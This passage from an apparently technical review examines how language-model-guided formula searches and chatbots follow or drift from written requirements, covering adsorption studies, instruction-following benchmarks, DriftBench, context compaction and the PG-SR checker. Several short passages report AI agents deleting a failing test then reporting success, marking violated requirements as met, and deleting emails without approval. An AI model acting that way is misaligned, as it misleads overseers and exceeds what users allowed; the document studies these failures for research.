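On nitrogen, the penalties nearly doubled the share of BMS's formulas that pass through the origin. On isobutane, they made both tools meet the slope requirement less often. Formal penalties are therefore not a reliable benchmark for written instructions. BMS may also satisfy "never falls" more often than its very low rates suggest, because Fox and colleagues count a formula as failing if the check runs out of time, and BMS sometimes writes formulas in a long, unsimplified form that would be slow to check.

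These percentages cover every formula a search generates, including the ones it discards. PySR makes huge numbers of random changes, so it can produce mostly bad candidates and still end with a good one. On nitrogen, with penalties on, it found the Langmuir formula even though 90% of its candidates did not pass through the origin. A search can also propose the right formula and later discard it, as GPT-4o did in some runs. Because a user receives only one formula or a short list, the pass rate among all candidates is only a rough guide to whether the formulas they receive obey the requirement.

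The GPT-4o result is also based on only one language model from 2024, two datasets and a prompt written partly in mathematical notation. A looser sentence, such as "make sure it behaves sensibly at low pressure", might work less well. GPT-4o's working notes mention Langmuir by name, and the Langmuir formula meets all three requirements. The tested instruction may therefore have worked partly by leading GPT-4o to a textbook formula, which wouldn't help on a problem that has none.

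### Why the origin requirement gained most

Sharlin and Josephson's brief explanation is that the measurements may not reflect the underlying thermodynamics. In the isobutane data, for example, no measurement forces the curve down to zero. Adding a constant to the single Langmuir term cuts the error about fortyfold, so a search guided by the error will keep the constant.

In its notes from one isobutane run, GPT-4o did this: it listed the formula with the constant among the existing candidates, noted its low error, and proposed another version of it. When the prompt requires the curve to pass through the origin, GPT-4o has to replace this easy improvement with another, such as a second Langmuir term, which makes the formula longer. Sharlin and Josephson report that the instruction had a more noticeable effect on isobutane than on nitrogen, as one would expect if the constant is the main problem.

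The other two requirements probably had less room to improve. The measured loading rises with pressure, so a curve that fits the data will usually rise as well. The four permitted operators meet much of the slope requirement, because any formula built from them is one polynomial divided by another. If such a formula tends to zero at zero pressure, its denominator isn't zero there once common factors cancel. Its slope there must therefore be finite, which leaves only the sign of the slope undetermined.

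The slope requirement would exclude more formulas if more operators were allowed. The Freundlich formula $c_1 p^{c_2}$ passes through the origin and never falls, but its slope at zero is infinite whenever $c_2$ is between 0 and 1. A test that allowed exponents might therefore show a larger gain on the slope requirement than this one did.

### More accurate or more obedient

The evidence is mixed on whether plain-language requirements also make the models more accurate. *MOBLLM* (Binbas, 2025), an MIT thesis, used language models to choose experiments and propose formulas for the results. It tested them on a hidden function of one variable and a hidden physical system. Natural-language constraints did not consistently improve accuracy. Language models with around 70 billion parameters didn't always outperform those with around 8 billion either, although the larger ones did use the physical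 context they received.

Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, which a journal published in 2026, reached a more positive result. They found that more informative prompts significantly improved the recovery of known physical behaviour from data. Their method lets a language model grade each formula during the search, which then minimises

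$$L = w_1 e + w_2 s + w_3 c, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}{3}.$$

Here $e$ is the mean squared error, $s$ is the number of symbols in the formula, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. The language model grades the formula from 0 to 1 for consistent units ($c_1$), simplicity ($c_2$) and physical realism ($c_3$). The researchers combined three symbolic regression libraries with three language models of about 7 billion parameters and tested the combinations on simulations of a falling ball, a simple oscillator and a wave.

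The difference in tasks is a more likely cause of the disagreement than the size of the language models, since both studies used small ones. A falling ball and an oscillator follow textbook equations, so a language model can recognise the right answer when the search comes close to it. The grading prompt even gives $x = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, the standard formula for motion under gravity, as an example of a formula that deserves high marks. Binbas's hidden function may have been much less recognisable. The language model in that study also chose the data points, and differences in how well it chose them could easily hide a small effect from the constraints.

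The language models had different jobs as well. Binbas's wrote the formulas, while those in Taskin and colleagues' study influenced which formulas survived.

It also matters whether a prompt adds information or a requirement. A prompt identifying the data as those of a damped oscillator points towards a small family of formulas. Requiring that the curve never fall excludes some formulas but leaves infinitely many, most of them wrong. This requirement can improve accuracy only if the search would otherwise have settled on a formula whose curve falls. Kronberger and colleagues found that formal shape constraints also mostly failed to improve test predictions.

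Neither study counted how often the formulas met a stated requirement, so neither can show whether language makes models more likely to meet one. A more accurate formula isn't necessarily more compliant, and the constant in the isobutane formula makes it more accurate but less compliant. Conversely, in Fox and colleagues' test on nitrogen adsorbed on a catalyst, the penalties raised the share of BMS's formulas that pass through the origin from 16% to 85%, but BMS still didn't find the accepted formula, and none of its accurate curves resembled it.

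Taskin and colleagues' score also shows how a search can favor a formula that breaks the requirement. One example in their prompt, $E = m + c$, has mismatched units. It gets 0.05 for units, 0.70 for simplicity and 0.15 for realism, so $c = 0.70$. The gravity formula gets $c = 0.11$. If the three weights were equal, that difference of 0.59 would count for less than one extra symbol in the formula. Averaging also lets a high simplicity score offset a low units score, which is a poor way to treat a hard requirement.

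### Scoring written evidence

Larger tests of obedience exist for science questions, though they don't involve a search for a model. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Each problem has one or more requirements, and most have several. The ten types of requirement include stating assumptions, checking boundary conditions, keeping units consistent and using a particular numerical method.

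Su and colleagues give each response two scores. One is based only on whether the final answer matches a reference solution. The other covers each requirement separately, based on whether the response contains explicit evidence of meeting it, tied to the symbols and values of the problem. Simple programs check this where possible. Otherwise, two language models judge the response, and it passes only if both agree. The judges must not fill in missing steps, so a response with a correct answer still fails this check if it leaves out the required evidence. The prompt tells the model being tested what evidence to include.

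GPT-5.2's pass rates vary widely by type:

| Requirement | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Experimental methods | 94.1% |
| Numerical methods | 82.4% |
| Definitions within the field | 81.9% |
| Boundary conditions | 74.8% |
| Consistent variable names | 73.1% |
| Assumptions | 65.3% |
| Terms that differ between fields | 52.4% |
| Symbols and constants | 41.2% |
| Units | 38.3% |
| Applicability range | 32.7% |

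Every language model's score for experimental methods is a multiple of one seventeenth, which implies that only 17 problems include this requirement and that GPT-5.2 passed 16 of them. This makes the top figure imprecise, because a single problem changes it by about six percentage points. The applicability figures imply 98 problems, of which GPT-5.2 passed 32. The small number of experimental problems can't explain such a wide gap between the two types.

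The required evidence differs a lot between types. For experimental methods, the response must describe a workable procedure, give checkable details, and explain how uncertainty affects the result. A response that answers the question properly will do much of this anyway. For applicability range, the response must name the approximation, state where it holds, and describe how it goes wrong elsewhere, all of which a solver can leave out and still get the right number. For example, the Langmuir formula is close to the straight line $(c_1/c_2)\,p$ at low pressure. A response that used this line would have to state that it holds only when $p$ is much smaller than $c_2$ and that it overestimates the loading at higher pressures.

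The applicability result matters for discovery tools because formulas often violate requirements outside the measured range. A user who asks for a formula and a statement of where it can be trusted may get the formula but no usable statement.

A language model can meet a requirement without writing out evidence that it did. GPT-4o, the model in the adsorption experiment, scored 0% on both units and boundary conditions in SciIF, each of which appears in about 120 problems. It probably often kept its units consistent without writing out the required check. In this respect, the SciIF score measures whether a model follows an instruction to document its work.

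A response can also pass on boundary conditions when its formula breaks a requirement, because it needs to show only one check. Suppose a discovery tool returned a formula and correctly calculated that its loading is zero at zero pressure. That would be evidence that the formula meets the origin requirement, but not the "never falls" requirement. The judges also look for false claims, but they may not catch them reliably. Sharlin and Josephson's approach avoids this problem by testing the formula itself and ignoring what the language model wrote about it, though it works only for requirements with a precise mathematical form.

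Meeting several requirements at once was much harder. GPT-5.2 met both requirements in 55.2% of the problems that had two. The result would be the same if it met each one about 74% of the time, independently of the other. The table compares what that assumption predicts for longer lists of requirements with what Su and colleagues found.

| Requirements per problem | Predicted if independent | GPT-5.2's actual rate |
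|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 41% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 30% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 5.9% |

The actual rate falls much faster than the prediction. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of tracking several requirements within one solution, but it may also occur because the harder types appear more often in the longer lists. The last figure is uncertain, since the percentages imply just two passes in 34 problems. Still, the adsorption prompt contained three requirements, and a formula that fails any of them is physically wrong. The separate pass rates in that study don't show how many formulas met all three.

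### Correct answers that break the requirements

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, tested newer language models on 2,527 science questions, some with images. They took existing questions and added requirements on matters such as units, methods, terminology, the number of atoms in a molecule and the format of the answer. Programs make the final decision on most requirements, and a language model judges those that depend on meaning, such as whether the response follows a set of analysis steps.

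GPT-5.2 met 85.6% of the unit requirements in Shen and colleagues' study, against 38.3% in SciIF. The questions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but differences in scoring could explain much of the gap. Shen and colleagues check whether the answer uses the specified units, while SciIF also requires units at the first mention of each key variable and a written check that the units are consistent.

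GPT-5.2 did best when the instruction named a scientific method to use (95.9%) or a sequence of steps to follow (94.2%). It did worse on requirements about numbers (68.6%), which include producing a molecule with a given count of atoms or bonds, and worst on capitalisation (51.3%). GPT-4 had similar trouble with counting. When Sharlin and Josephson asked it for formulas of length 17, it produced formulas of the wrong length and measured their length incorrectly. They concluded that ordinary software handles such tasks better and more cheaply.

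Shen and colleagues also measured how closely correctness and obedience go together. They sorted each language model's responses into four groups and calculated the phi coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of responses that are correct and meet every requirement, $b$ the number that are correct but break at least one, $c$ the number that are wrong but meet every requirement, and $d$ the number that are wrong and break at least one. A value of 1 means correctness and obedience always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

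| Language model | $\phi$ |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.15 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.07 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.01 |

All the values are low, although five of the six are statistically distinguishable from zero because there are so many questions. Correctness is therefore a poor predictor of obedience. For every language model in the table, fewer than 30% of responses were both correct and fully obedient. About 20% were correct but broke at least one requirement. For several models, more than 30% were wrong but met every requirement, and this group is more worrying for anyone who treats obedience as a sign of quality.

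These rates are probably out of date, because stronger language models have appeared since. Rates can change quickly from one model to a later one. On SciIF's boundary conditions, GPT-4o scored 0% and GPT-5.2 scored 74.8%. Size alone helped less in Shen and colleagues' tests, where InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters met all the requirements about as often as it did with 8 billion.

Requirements can also make the answers less accurate. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B the same questions with and without the added requirements, and both were generally more accurate without them. The researchers suggest that attending to the instructions somewhat reduces accuracy.

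One physics example shows how following an instruction can make an answer wrong. The question asks for the range of a resistance $R$ in a circuit whose battery has an internal resistance $r$ of 0.1 ohms, and the response must be entirely in lowercase. The language model solved the problem correctly but broke the lowercase requirement by using capital letters such as $R$ in its working. Its final line complied, giving the answer as $1.9\,\Omega \le r \le 9.9\,\Omega$, but this is false because $r$ in the question is the battery's internal resistance.

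## How requirements get lost during a long search

A search can begin with models that meet a requirement and end with one that doesn't, even though the user's instruction never changed. Researchers call this drift. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe drift in teams of AI agents as a rule's loss of "operational force". The rule still appears in the prompt or a summary, but the agents no longer follow it. In one of their examples, a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

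In a discovery tool, drift can have two causes. The language model may stop acting on the requirement when it writes candidates, or the selection rule may favour candidates that break it. Evidence for the first cause comes from studies of proposal writing and general agent tasks, while evidence for the second comes from actual searches for a formula.

### Models that restate a requirement and break it

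*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced DriftBench, a test based on 38 research briefs. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight hard requirements and a few banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the size of measles outbreaks. The study must cover at least 20 counties, exclude any with fewer than 10,000 residents, and not simulate how the disease spreads.

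Seven language models wrote proposals under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 scored runs:

- **Single-shot:** the model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** the conversation has six turns, and between the first and last the user only says "Continue."
- **Pressure:** the user asks for improvements over six turns, for example "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible."
- **Checkpointed:** the user applies the same pressure, but also asks the model to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4.

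In every condition, the system prompt told the model to refuse any change that would break a hard requirement.

A judge then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully meets every hard requirement, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly violates one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the average fell from 3.77 in single-shot runs to 3.45 under pressure. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores, but its average fell by about the same amount, from 3.24 to 2.90.

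The requests for improvement seem to have caused the fall, since the extra turns alone don't explain it. About 31% of proposals scored below 4 in the neutral condition and 33% in the single-shot condition, compared with 53% under pressure. This effect is a concern for discovery tools, where every round is a request to improve on the last one.

To test whether the models had lost track of the brief, Kruthof asked them after each of the first five turns to reproduce the objective, requirements and banned moves word for word. These probes ran in separate copies of the conversation, so the answers never appeared in the main one. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the model got at least 80% of the items right in the last probe but its final proposal scored below 4. The table gives the share of such runs.

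| Language model | Pressure, Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge | Checkpointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.1% |

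Opus 4.6 judged the checkpointed runs, except for Sonnet's, which GPT-5.4 judged. Sonnet's 86.8% is therefore comparable with its 98.7%, not its 75.0%.

Forgetting can't explain these rates. Every model passed the 80% mark in every pressure run, once Kruthof repeated some Gemini Pro probes that an output limit had cut short. The brief also stayed in the prompt throughout, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The probe shows that a model can find and copy the requirements when asked, but it doesn't measure how much they influence the model while it writes a proposal. Kruthof leaves the cause open, but one possibility is that the model gives too much weight to the latest request.

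On the measles brief, for example, Gemini Flash-Lite set the minimum population at 1,000 instead of 10,000 in its first proposal. The model repeated the error in every later checklist and marked the requirement as met, yet it restated the correct figure after turn 5. This mistake came before any pressure, so it isn't really drift. The "knows but violates" rate describes the final proposal and includes errors that were there from the start. When Opus scored Flash-Lite's pressure runs turn by turn, the rate was already 42% at turn 1, then rose to 79% at turn 2 and 87% by turn 5.

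The models' own checklists were almost useless as a warning. In the pressure and checkpointed runs of the five commercial models, judges that checked each requirement separately found 282 that the proposals had stretched or violated. The models included 229 of these in their final checklists, where they marked 223 as met, six without a clear verdict and none as unmet.

The Opus judge rated most of these failures as small. A proposal that handles one requirement ambiguously gets a 3, which is enough to count as a violation, and 91% of the "knows but violates" runs under pressure scored exactly 3. On average, proposals failed to satisfy between 2.6% and 15.2% of requirements, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 found at least one clear violation in about a third of the "knows but violates" runs under pressure, and human raters also found more outright violations than Opus did.

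A soft requirement such as "interpretable to an ecologist" can be interpreted too loosely, as arguably happened with BoxLM's predator-prey model, but a formula either meets a hard requirement such as "the curve never falls" or it doesn't.

### What reminders repaired

The checkpoints helped some models. The "knows but violates" rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen and from 98.7% to 86.8% for Sonnet. Sonnet's improvement may have been larger, because an output limit cut off many of its proposals. Among the Sonnet proposals that finished normally, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20. The rate barely changed for Llama and Flash-Lite and didn't change for Gemini Pro. The checkpoints also left most of the added complexity in place. On a scale from 0 to 4 for unnecessary elaboration, with 4 the most elaborate, the average was 1.83 under pressure and 1.64 with checkpoints.

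Timing may be part of the problem. In the turn-by-turn scores, 88% of Flash-Lite's fall in adherence happened at turn 2, before the first checkpoint. To follow a reminder given at the checkpoint, the model has to undo work it has already done.

Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder with four of the models. A second language model checked each proposal and, if it saw a clear violation, named the broken requirement before the next turn. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76% to 50%, but the other three models showed no detectable change. This suggests even an accurate warning may not be enough, although each of the four had only 38 runs and the checking model could make mistakes.

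### Prohibitions in long conversations

DriftBench's conversations are short by design, so they can't show what happens over dozens of turns. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested longer conversations with an agent that debugs a simulated web application. At turn 2, the agent reads a policy with three demands and five prohibitions, all about formatting or wording. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against each rule.

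The study covers 12 language models but breaks down results by rule for only four. Mistral Large 3 shows the clearest contrast. The figures are the share of its 30 reports at each turn that followed each rule.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
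| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The paper's title is broader than these results. Two of the five prohibitions decayed badly, while the other three mostly held. Qwen 3.5 fell from 60% to 10% on bullet points, but it also left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports, so its failures were not limited to prohibitions. Gemma 4 had almost no violations at any length.

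Gamage's explanation is that the policy loses influence as other text accumulates. The experiment can't rule out that the model is instead copying its earlier responses. Every response with an incident number gives the model an example to follow, but a response without bullet points doesn't show as clearly that they are prohibited. Once the model uses bullet points, the conversation also contains an example of breaking the rule.

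DriftBench's results suggest the opposite. Across its four conditions, proposals violated prohibitions less often than any other type of requirement, in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources such as money. The findings may differ because language models use bullet points and code blocks by habit but have no similar habit of adding a banned dataset. Substantive prohibitions can still fail in a long conversation. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, and at turn 17 it recommended $349 headphones.

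None of these experiments tests an instruction such as "do not use this variable" in a search for a model, where behaviour may well differ. BoxLM and the GPT-4o adsorption search build a new prompt each round, so the instruction is less likely to be lost than in a tool that runs as one long conversation. However, a forbidden variable that predicts well improves the fit, which favours its use in the search regardless of the language model's habits.

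The user can often avoid the problem by deleting the variable's column from the data before the search starts, so that no formula can contain it. An instruction is needed only for a narrower rule, such as allowing the variable in one equation but not in another.

An agent can also lose an instruction altogether during a long conversation. When the text approaches the limit of the context window, many agent systems replace it with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

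Wang and colleagues then ran broader tests on chat, tool use and long research tasks, and found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate program extracted the instructions and added them after the summary, more than 90% survived. A discovery tool that summarises its own history could protect the user's requirement in the same way, as tools that insert the requirement into every new prompt already do.

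### How selection discards the right formula

In Sharlin and Josephson's isobutane search, the target was the formula with two Langmuir terms, which is longer than its close rivals. To encourage longer formulas, they extended the search to 50 rounds and sent only the five formulas with the lowest error back to GPT-4o. In some runs, the search found the target formula and then dropped it because newer formulas with lower errors replaced it in the top five. The same thing happened on the nitrogen data. They gave GPT-4o no conversation history, so a long conversation could not have caused these losses.

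The loss did no harm in this case because the researchers also compared formulas from the whole search by accuracy and length, so they could still recover the target. These runs didn't include the three written requirements for an adsorption curve, so they show how a search can lose a correct formula but not how often it violates an instruction. But adding the requirements to the prompt wouldn't have changed the selection rule, which depends only on error.

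For the requirement that the curve passes through the origin, a ranking by error has a built-in bias. Take any formula $f_c(p)$ that passes through the origin, where $c$ stands for its adjustable constants, and add a free constant $k$. With $n$ measurements $(p_i, q_i)$, the best achievable errors satisfy

$$\min_{c,\,k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(q_i - f_c(p_i) - k\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(q_i - f_c(p_i)\bigr)^2 ,$$

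because $k=0$ is one of the options on the left. So adding a constant never makes the best fit worse. With noisy data, the best $k$ is almost never exactly zero, which means that the new formula misses the origin and ranks higher. Five formulas like this are enough to push the original off a list of five.

The language model can easily supply such formulas. Sharlin and Josephson noticed while developing their prompts that the models kept adding linear terms to earlier formulas to improve accuracy. One formula in GPT-4o's isobutane notes is

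$$q = c_0 + \frac{c_1 p}{c_2 + p} - c_3\,p,$$

with an error of 0.00108, compared with 0.00118 for the version without the last term. It misses the origin unless $c_0$ is zero. If $c_3$ is positive, the curve also falls at high enough pressures, because the middle term levels off while the last one keeps growing.

Selection can then affect what the language model writes. In early tests, the researchers put a few formulas in the prompt only to show the required format, and GPT-4 returned those exact formulas. If the best-scoring examples in a prompt break a requirement, the next candidates will probably break it too, even if the same prompt includes the instruction.

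Selecting formulas for both accuracy and brevity doesn't solve the problem, as Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*. They used the tip of a microscope to apply voltage pulses to a thin film, which reverses the electrical polarisation of a small region. PySR then searched for a formula for the region's radius $r$ in terms of the voltage $V$ and the pulse duration $t$. There are physical reasons to expect the radius to depend on both.

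PySR's standard rule considers formulas with an error close to the lowest and picks the one with the highest value of

$$S = -\frac{\Delta \log L}{\Delta C},$$

where $L$ is the error and $C$ the complexity. The score is the improvement in fit for each unit of added complexity, compared with the next simpler formula. After five measurements, the rule chose a formula that used both variables. After 55, it chose $r = 0.00671\,V$, which ignores duration. Going from a constant to a formula with voltage had improved the fit a lot for little extra complexity, while adding duration improved it less and made the formula longer.

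The search had also found $r = (0.000786\log t + 0.00781)\,V$. This formula predicts that, at a fixed voltage, the radius more than doubles as pulse duration increases from 0.01 to 10 seconds, the range in the experiment. The chosen formula leaves out the effect of pulse duration.

Slautin and colleagues had a language model, Gemini, rate each formula's physical plausibility from 0 to 10, with a rule that the radius must depend on both voltage and duration. It gave the voltage-only formula a 2 and the logarithmic one an 8. Over the whole experiment, the formulas with the highest ratings predicted later measurements about as well as those with the lowest error. Requiring both variables therefore did little to reduce accuracy here, although the researchers don't treat the comparison as a rigorous test. They also warn that the rule could penalise valid special cases in which duration doesn't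 matter.

PySR itself never received the requirement. Gemini could only choose among the formulas that PySR had kept for their balance of error and complexity, and Slautin and colleagues note that these may not include a physically sound one. If they don't, rating them for plausibility at the end cannot supply it.

Newer searches don't always select formulas by error alone. *L2G-SR* (2026) describes a tool that sometimes builds on the formula with the lowest error and sometimes on the one whose structure it predicts to be closest to the unknown target. Selecting by structure could keep a promising formula in use even if it fits slightly worse. But neither measure includes the user's requirement, and the final choice still favours simple formulas among the best fits.

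A developer could identify the cause by counting how many of the proposed formulas and how many of the retained ones meet the requirement in each round. If most proposals comply but few of the retained formulas do, the selection rule is at fault, and repeating the instruction won't fix it. If compliance falls first among the proposals, the language model or its examples are the more likely cause. Sharlin and Josephson's published pass rates combine all the rounds of a run, so they can't show whether compliance fell during the search.

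## Turning a requirement into a test a program can run

To count how many formulas meet a requirement in each round, a developer needs a checker, a program that tests each formula against the requirement. A search can also use the checker to reject formulas or lower their scores, so the requirement affects selection as well as the prompt. But a checker needs an exact condition, and a requirement written in English can often be interpreted as several different conditions.

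### Choosing a reading

Suppose a lender wants a formula for the risk that a borrower won't repay. The instruction is that estimated risk must rise with debt-to-income, which is the borrower's debt payments as a share of income. The tool returns

$$r = 0.9u - 0.4d,$$

where $d$ is debt-to-income and $u$ is utilisation, the share of available credit that the borrower is already using. Both are on a scale where 1 is a typical difference between borrowers. People with more debt also tend to use more of their credit, and in this lender's data $u$ rises by 0.6 on average when $d$ rises by 1.

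One way to test the formula is to compare borrowers as they appear in the data. When $d$ rises by 1, the average change in estimated risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = +0.14,$$

so the formula passes. The other way is to change $d$ and hold $u$ fixed. The change is then $-0.4$, so the formula fails.

The lender could reasonably mean either. In the first reading, a chart of average risk against debt-to-income would slope upwards. The second describes one applicant who takes out a car loan while their credit card debt stays the same. The formula gives this person a lower risk because they have more debt, which would be hard to defend.

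The second test uses only the formula, but the first also depends on the borrowers, so its result can change even when the formula doesn't. If $u$ rose by only 0.4 for each unit of $d$ in another region, the average change would be $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = -0.04$, and the same formula would fail the first test.

Software often uses the second reading by default. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model builds formulas from measurements of physical systems. Users can enter nine types of formal requirement. One, monotonicity, sets the sign of the formula's slope in one variable, with the others held constant. A lender who picked it for "risk must rise with debt" might not notice that it applies only one reading of that phrase.

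"Must rise" also leaves unclear whether the curve may stay flat. In one of ASPIRE's test systems, a motor turns a disc against dry friction, and the disc's acceleration must never decrease as the voltage increases. Requiring the acceleration to increase would be wrong, because friction can hold the disc still while the voltage rises.

If the user leaves such details out, a language model has to fill them in. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models do this with 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather, the figure was 22.9%. Models may do similarly badly on an unstated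 requirement about how a curve behaves outside the measured range.

The guesses were also unstable. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. So a user whose tool guessed correctly last month can't assume that it will do so again. But stating every requirement can also hurt performance, which fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues added requirements to the prompt.

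A tool can instead ask the user which interpretation they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which follow-up exchanges improved the results of bug-fixing agents, but the agents had trouble detecting ambiguous instructions. ASPIRE's agent can ask about anything that would affect a modelling choice. If the user doesn't know the answer, the agent must state what it assumed and how that limits the result.

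"Interpretable" is harder to define because model builders use it for different properties. Derner and colleagues want a formula with a small set of named parameters, which a program can count. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studies models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Kumar describes one type as inherently interpretable because it adds up separate curves, one for each input, that an engineer can plot. A program can check for that structure, but the curves in Kumar's model consist of 4,043 small steps, so nobody could write the model as a short formula. The ecologist in BoxLM's predator-prey experiment wanted terms with a biological meaning, which neither test would detect. A user who asks only for an interpretable model leaves the tool to choose among these properties.

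### How PG-SR builds and enforces a checker

*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PG-SR, a tool that turns background knowledge into a checker and uses it throughout the search. PG-SR is meant to avoid pseudo-equations, the paper's term for equations that fit the data well but contradict scientific principles. One example is the isobutane formula that predicts gas on the solid at zero pressure. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a differential equation that passes a standard numerical test with zero residuals but completely misses the true dynamics.

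PG-SR's checker comes from a language model and human experts working in turn. The language model first reads a description of the problem and lists relevant knowledge. The experts compare this list with patterns in the data and keep the items they trust. The language model then writes a Python program that tests for those items. For a dataset on the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, the list includes these requirements:

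- Growth is zero when there are no bacteria.
- Growth is zero or negative at lethal temperatures or acidity levels.
- Growth has a single peak as temperature changes, and likewise for acidity.

The experts' manual step gives someone a chance to notice that a sentence can be read two ways. Xiao and colleagues regard this manual work as a limitation and hope to automate it, which would remove that safeguard.

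During PG-SR's search, a language model writes formulas and an optimiser fits their constants. The checker then gives each formula a value $V$, which is 1 if the formula meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A formula may fail solely because of its fitted constants, so PG-SR refits a failing formula from new starting values up to ten times. It also has a repair step, in which the language model's prompt includes the requirement that the formula broke.

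The score combines $V$ with the fit. PG-SR divides its candidates into separate groups and rescales the fit within each group to a number $\tilde S$ between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} (1-\beta) + 2\beta \tilde S & \text{if } V = 1,\\ \sigma(t)\bigl[(1-\beta) + 2\beta \tilde S\bigr] - \delta(t) & \text{if } V = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the fraction of the search completed, and $\beta$ sets how much the fit matters. A formula that breaks a requirement has its score multiplied by $\sigma(t)$ and then reduced by $\delta(t)$, where

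$$\phi(t) = \frac{B^t - 1}{B - 1}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - \eta\,\phi(t)\bigr), \qquad \delta(t) = \alpha\,\phi(t).$$

The function $\phi$ rises from 0 at the start of the search to 1 at the end, slowly at first and then faster. With a larger $B$, more of the rise comes late in the search. The constants $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the penalty.

For example, with $\beta = \eta = \alpha = 0.5$ and $B = 10$, a formula that meets the requirement and has a fit of $\tilde S = 0.6$ always scores $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. A formula that breaks the requirement but has the best fit ($\tilde S = 1$) starts at $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Halfway through, $\phi = (\sqrt{10} - 1)/9 \approx 0.24$, so its score falls to $0.88 \times 1.5 - 0.12 \approx 1.20$.

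| Point in the search | $\phi$ | Breaks a requirement, best fit | Obeys, fit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| End | 1 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

The formula that passes the checker overtakes the one that fails about 59% of the way through the search. This also happens with the settings that Xiao and colleagues used ($\beta = 0.6$, $\eta = 1$, $\alpha = 1.2$, $B = 60$). In roughly the last fifth of the search, any formula that passes outranks any that fails, however well the failing one fits the data.

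The delay helps prevent the stalling that Fox and colleagues saw when they discarded every formula that broke a rule. They also tried a fixed penalty, but a formula that broke a rule could still score well if it fitted the data closely enough. PG-SR's penalty starts at zero and grows until no improvement in fit can outweigh it.

Early in the search, however, formulas that break requirements have a lot of influence. The score determines which formulas PG-SR shows the language model as examples, and at the initial settings a formula that scores 0.4 higher than another is about 55 times as likely to be chosen. The checker also treats a formula that breaks one requirement the same as one that breaks all of them.

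### Obedience and extrapolation

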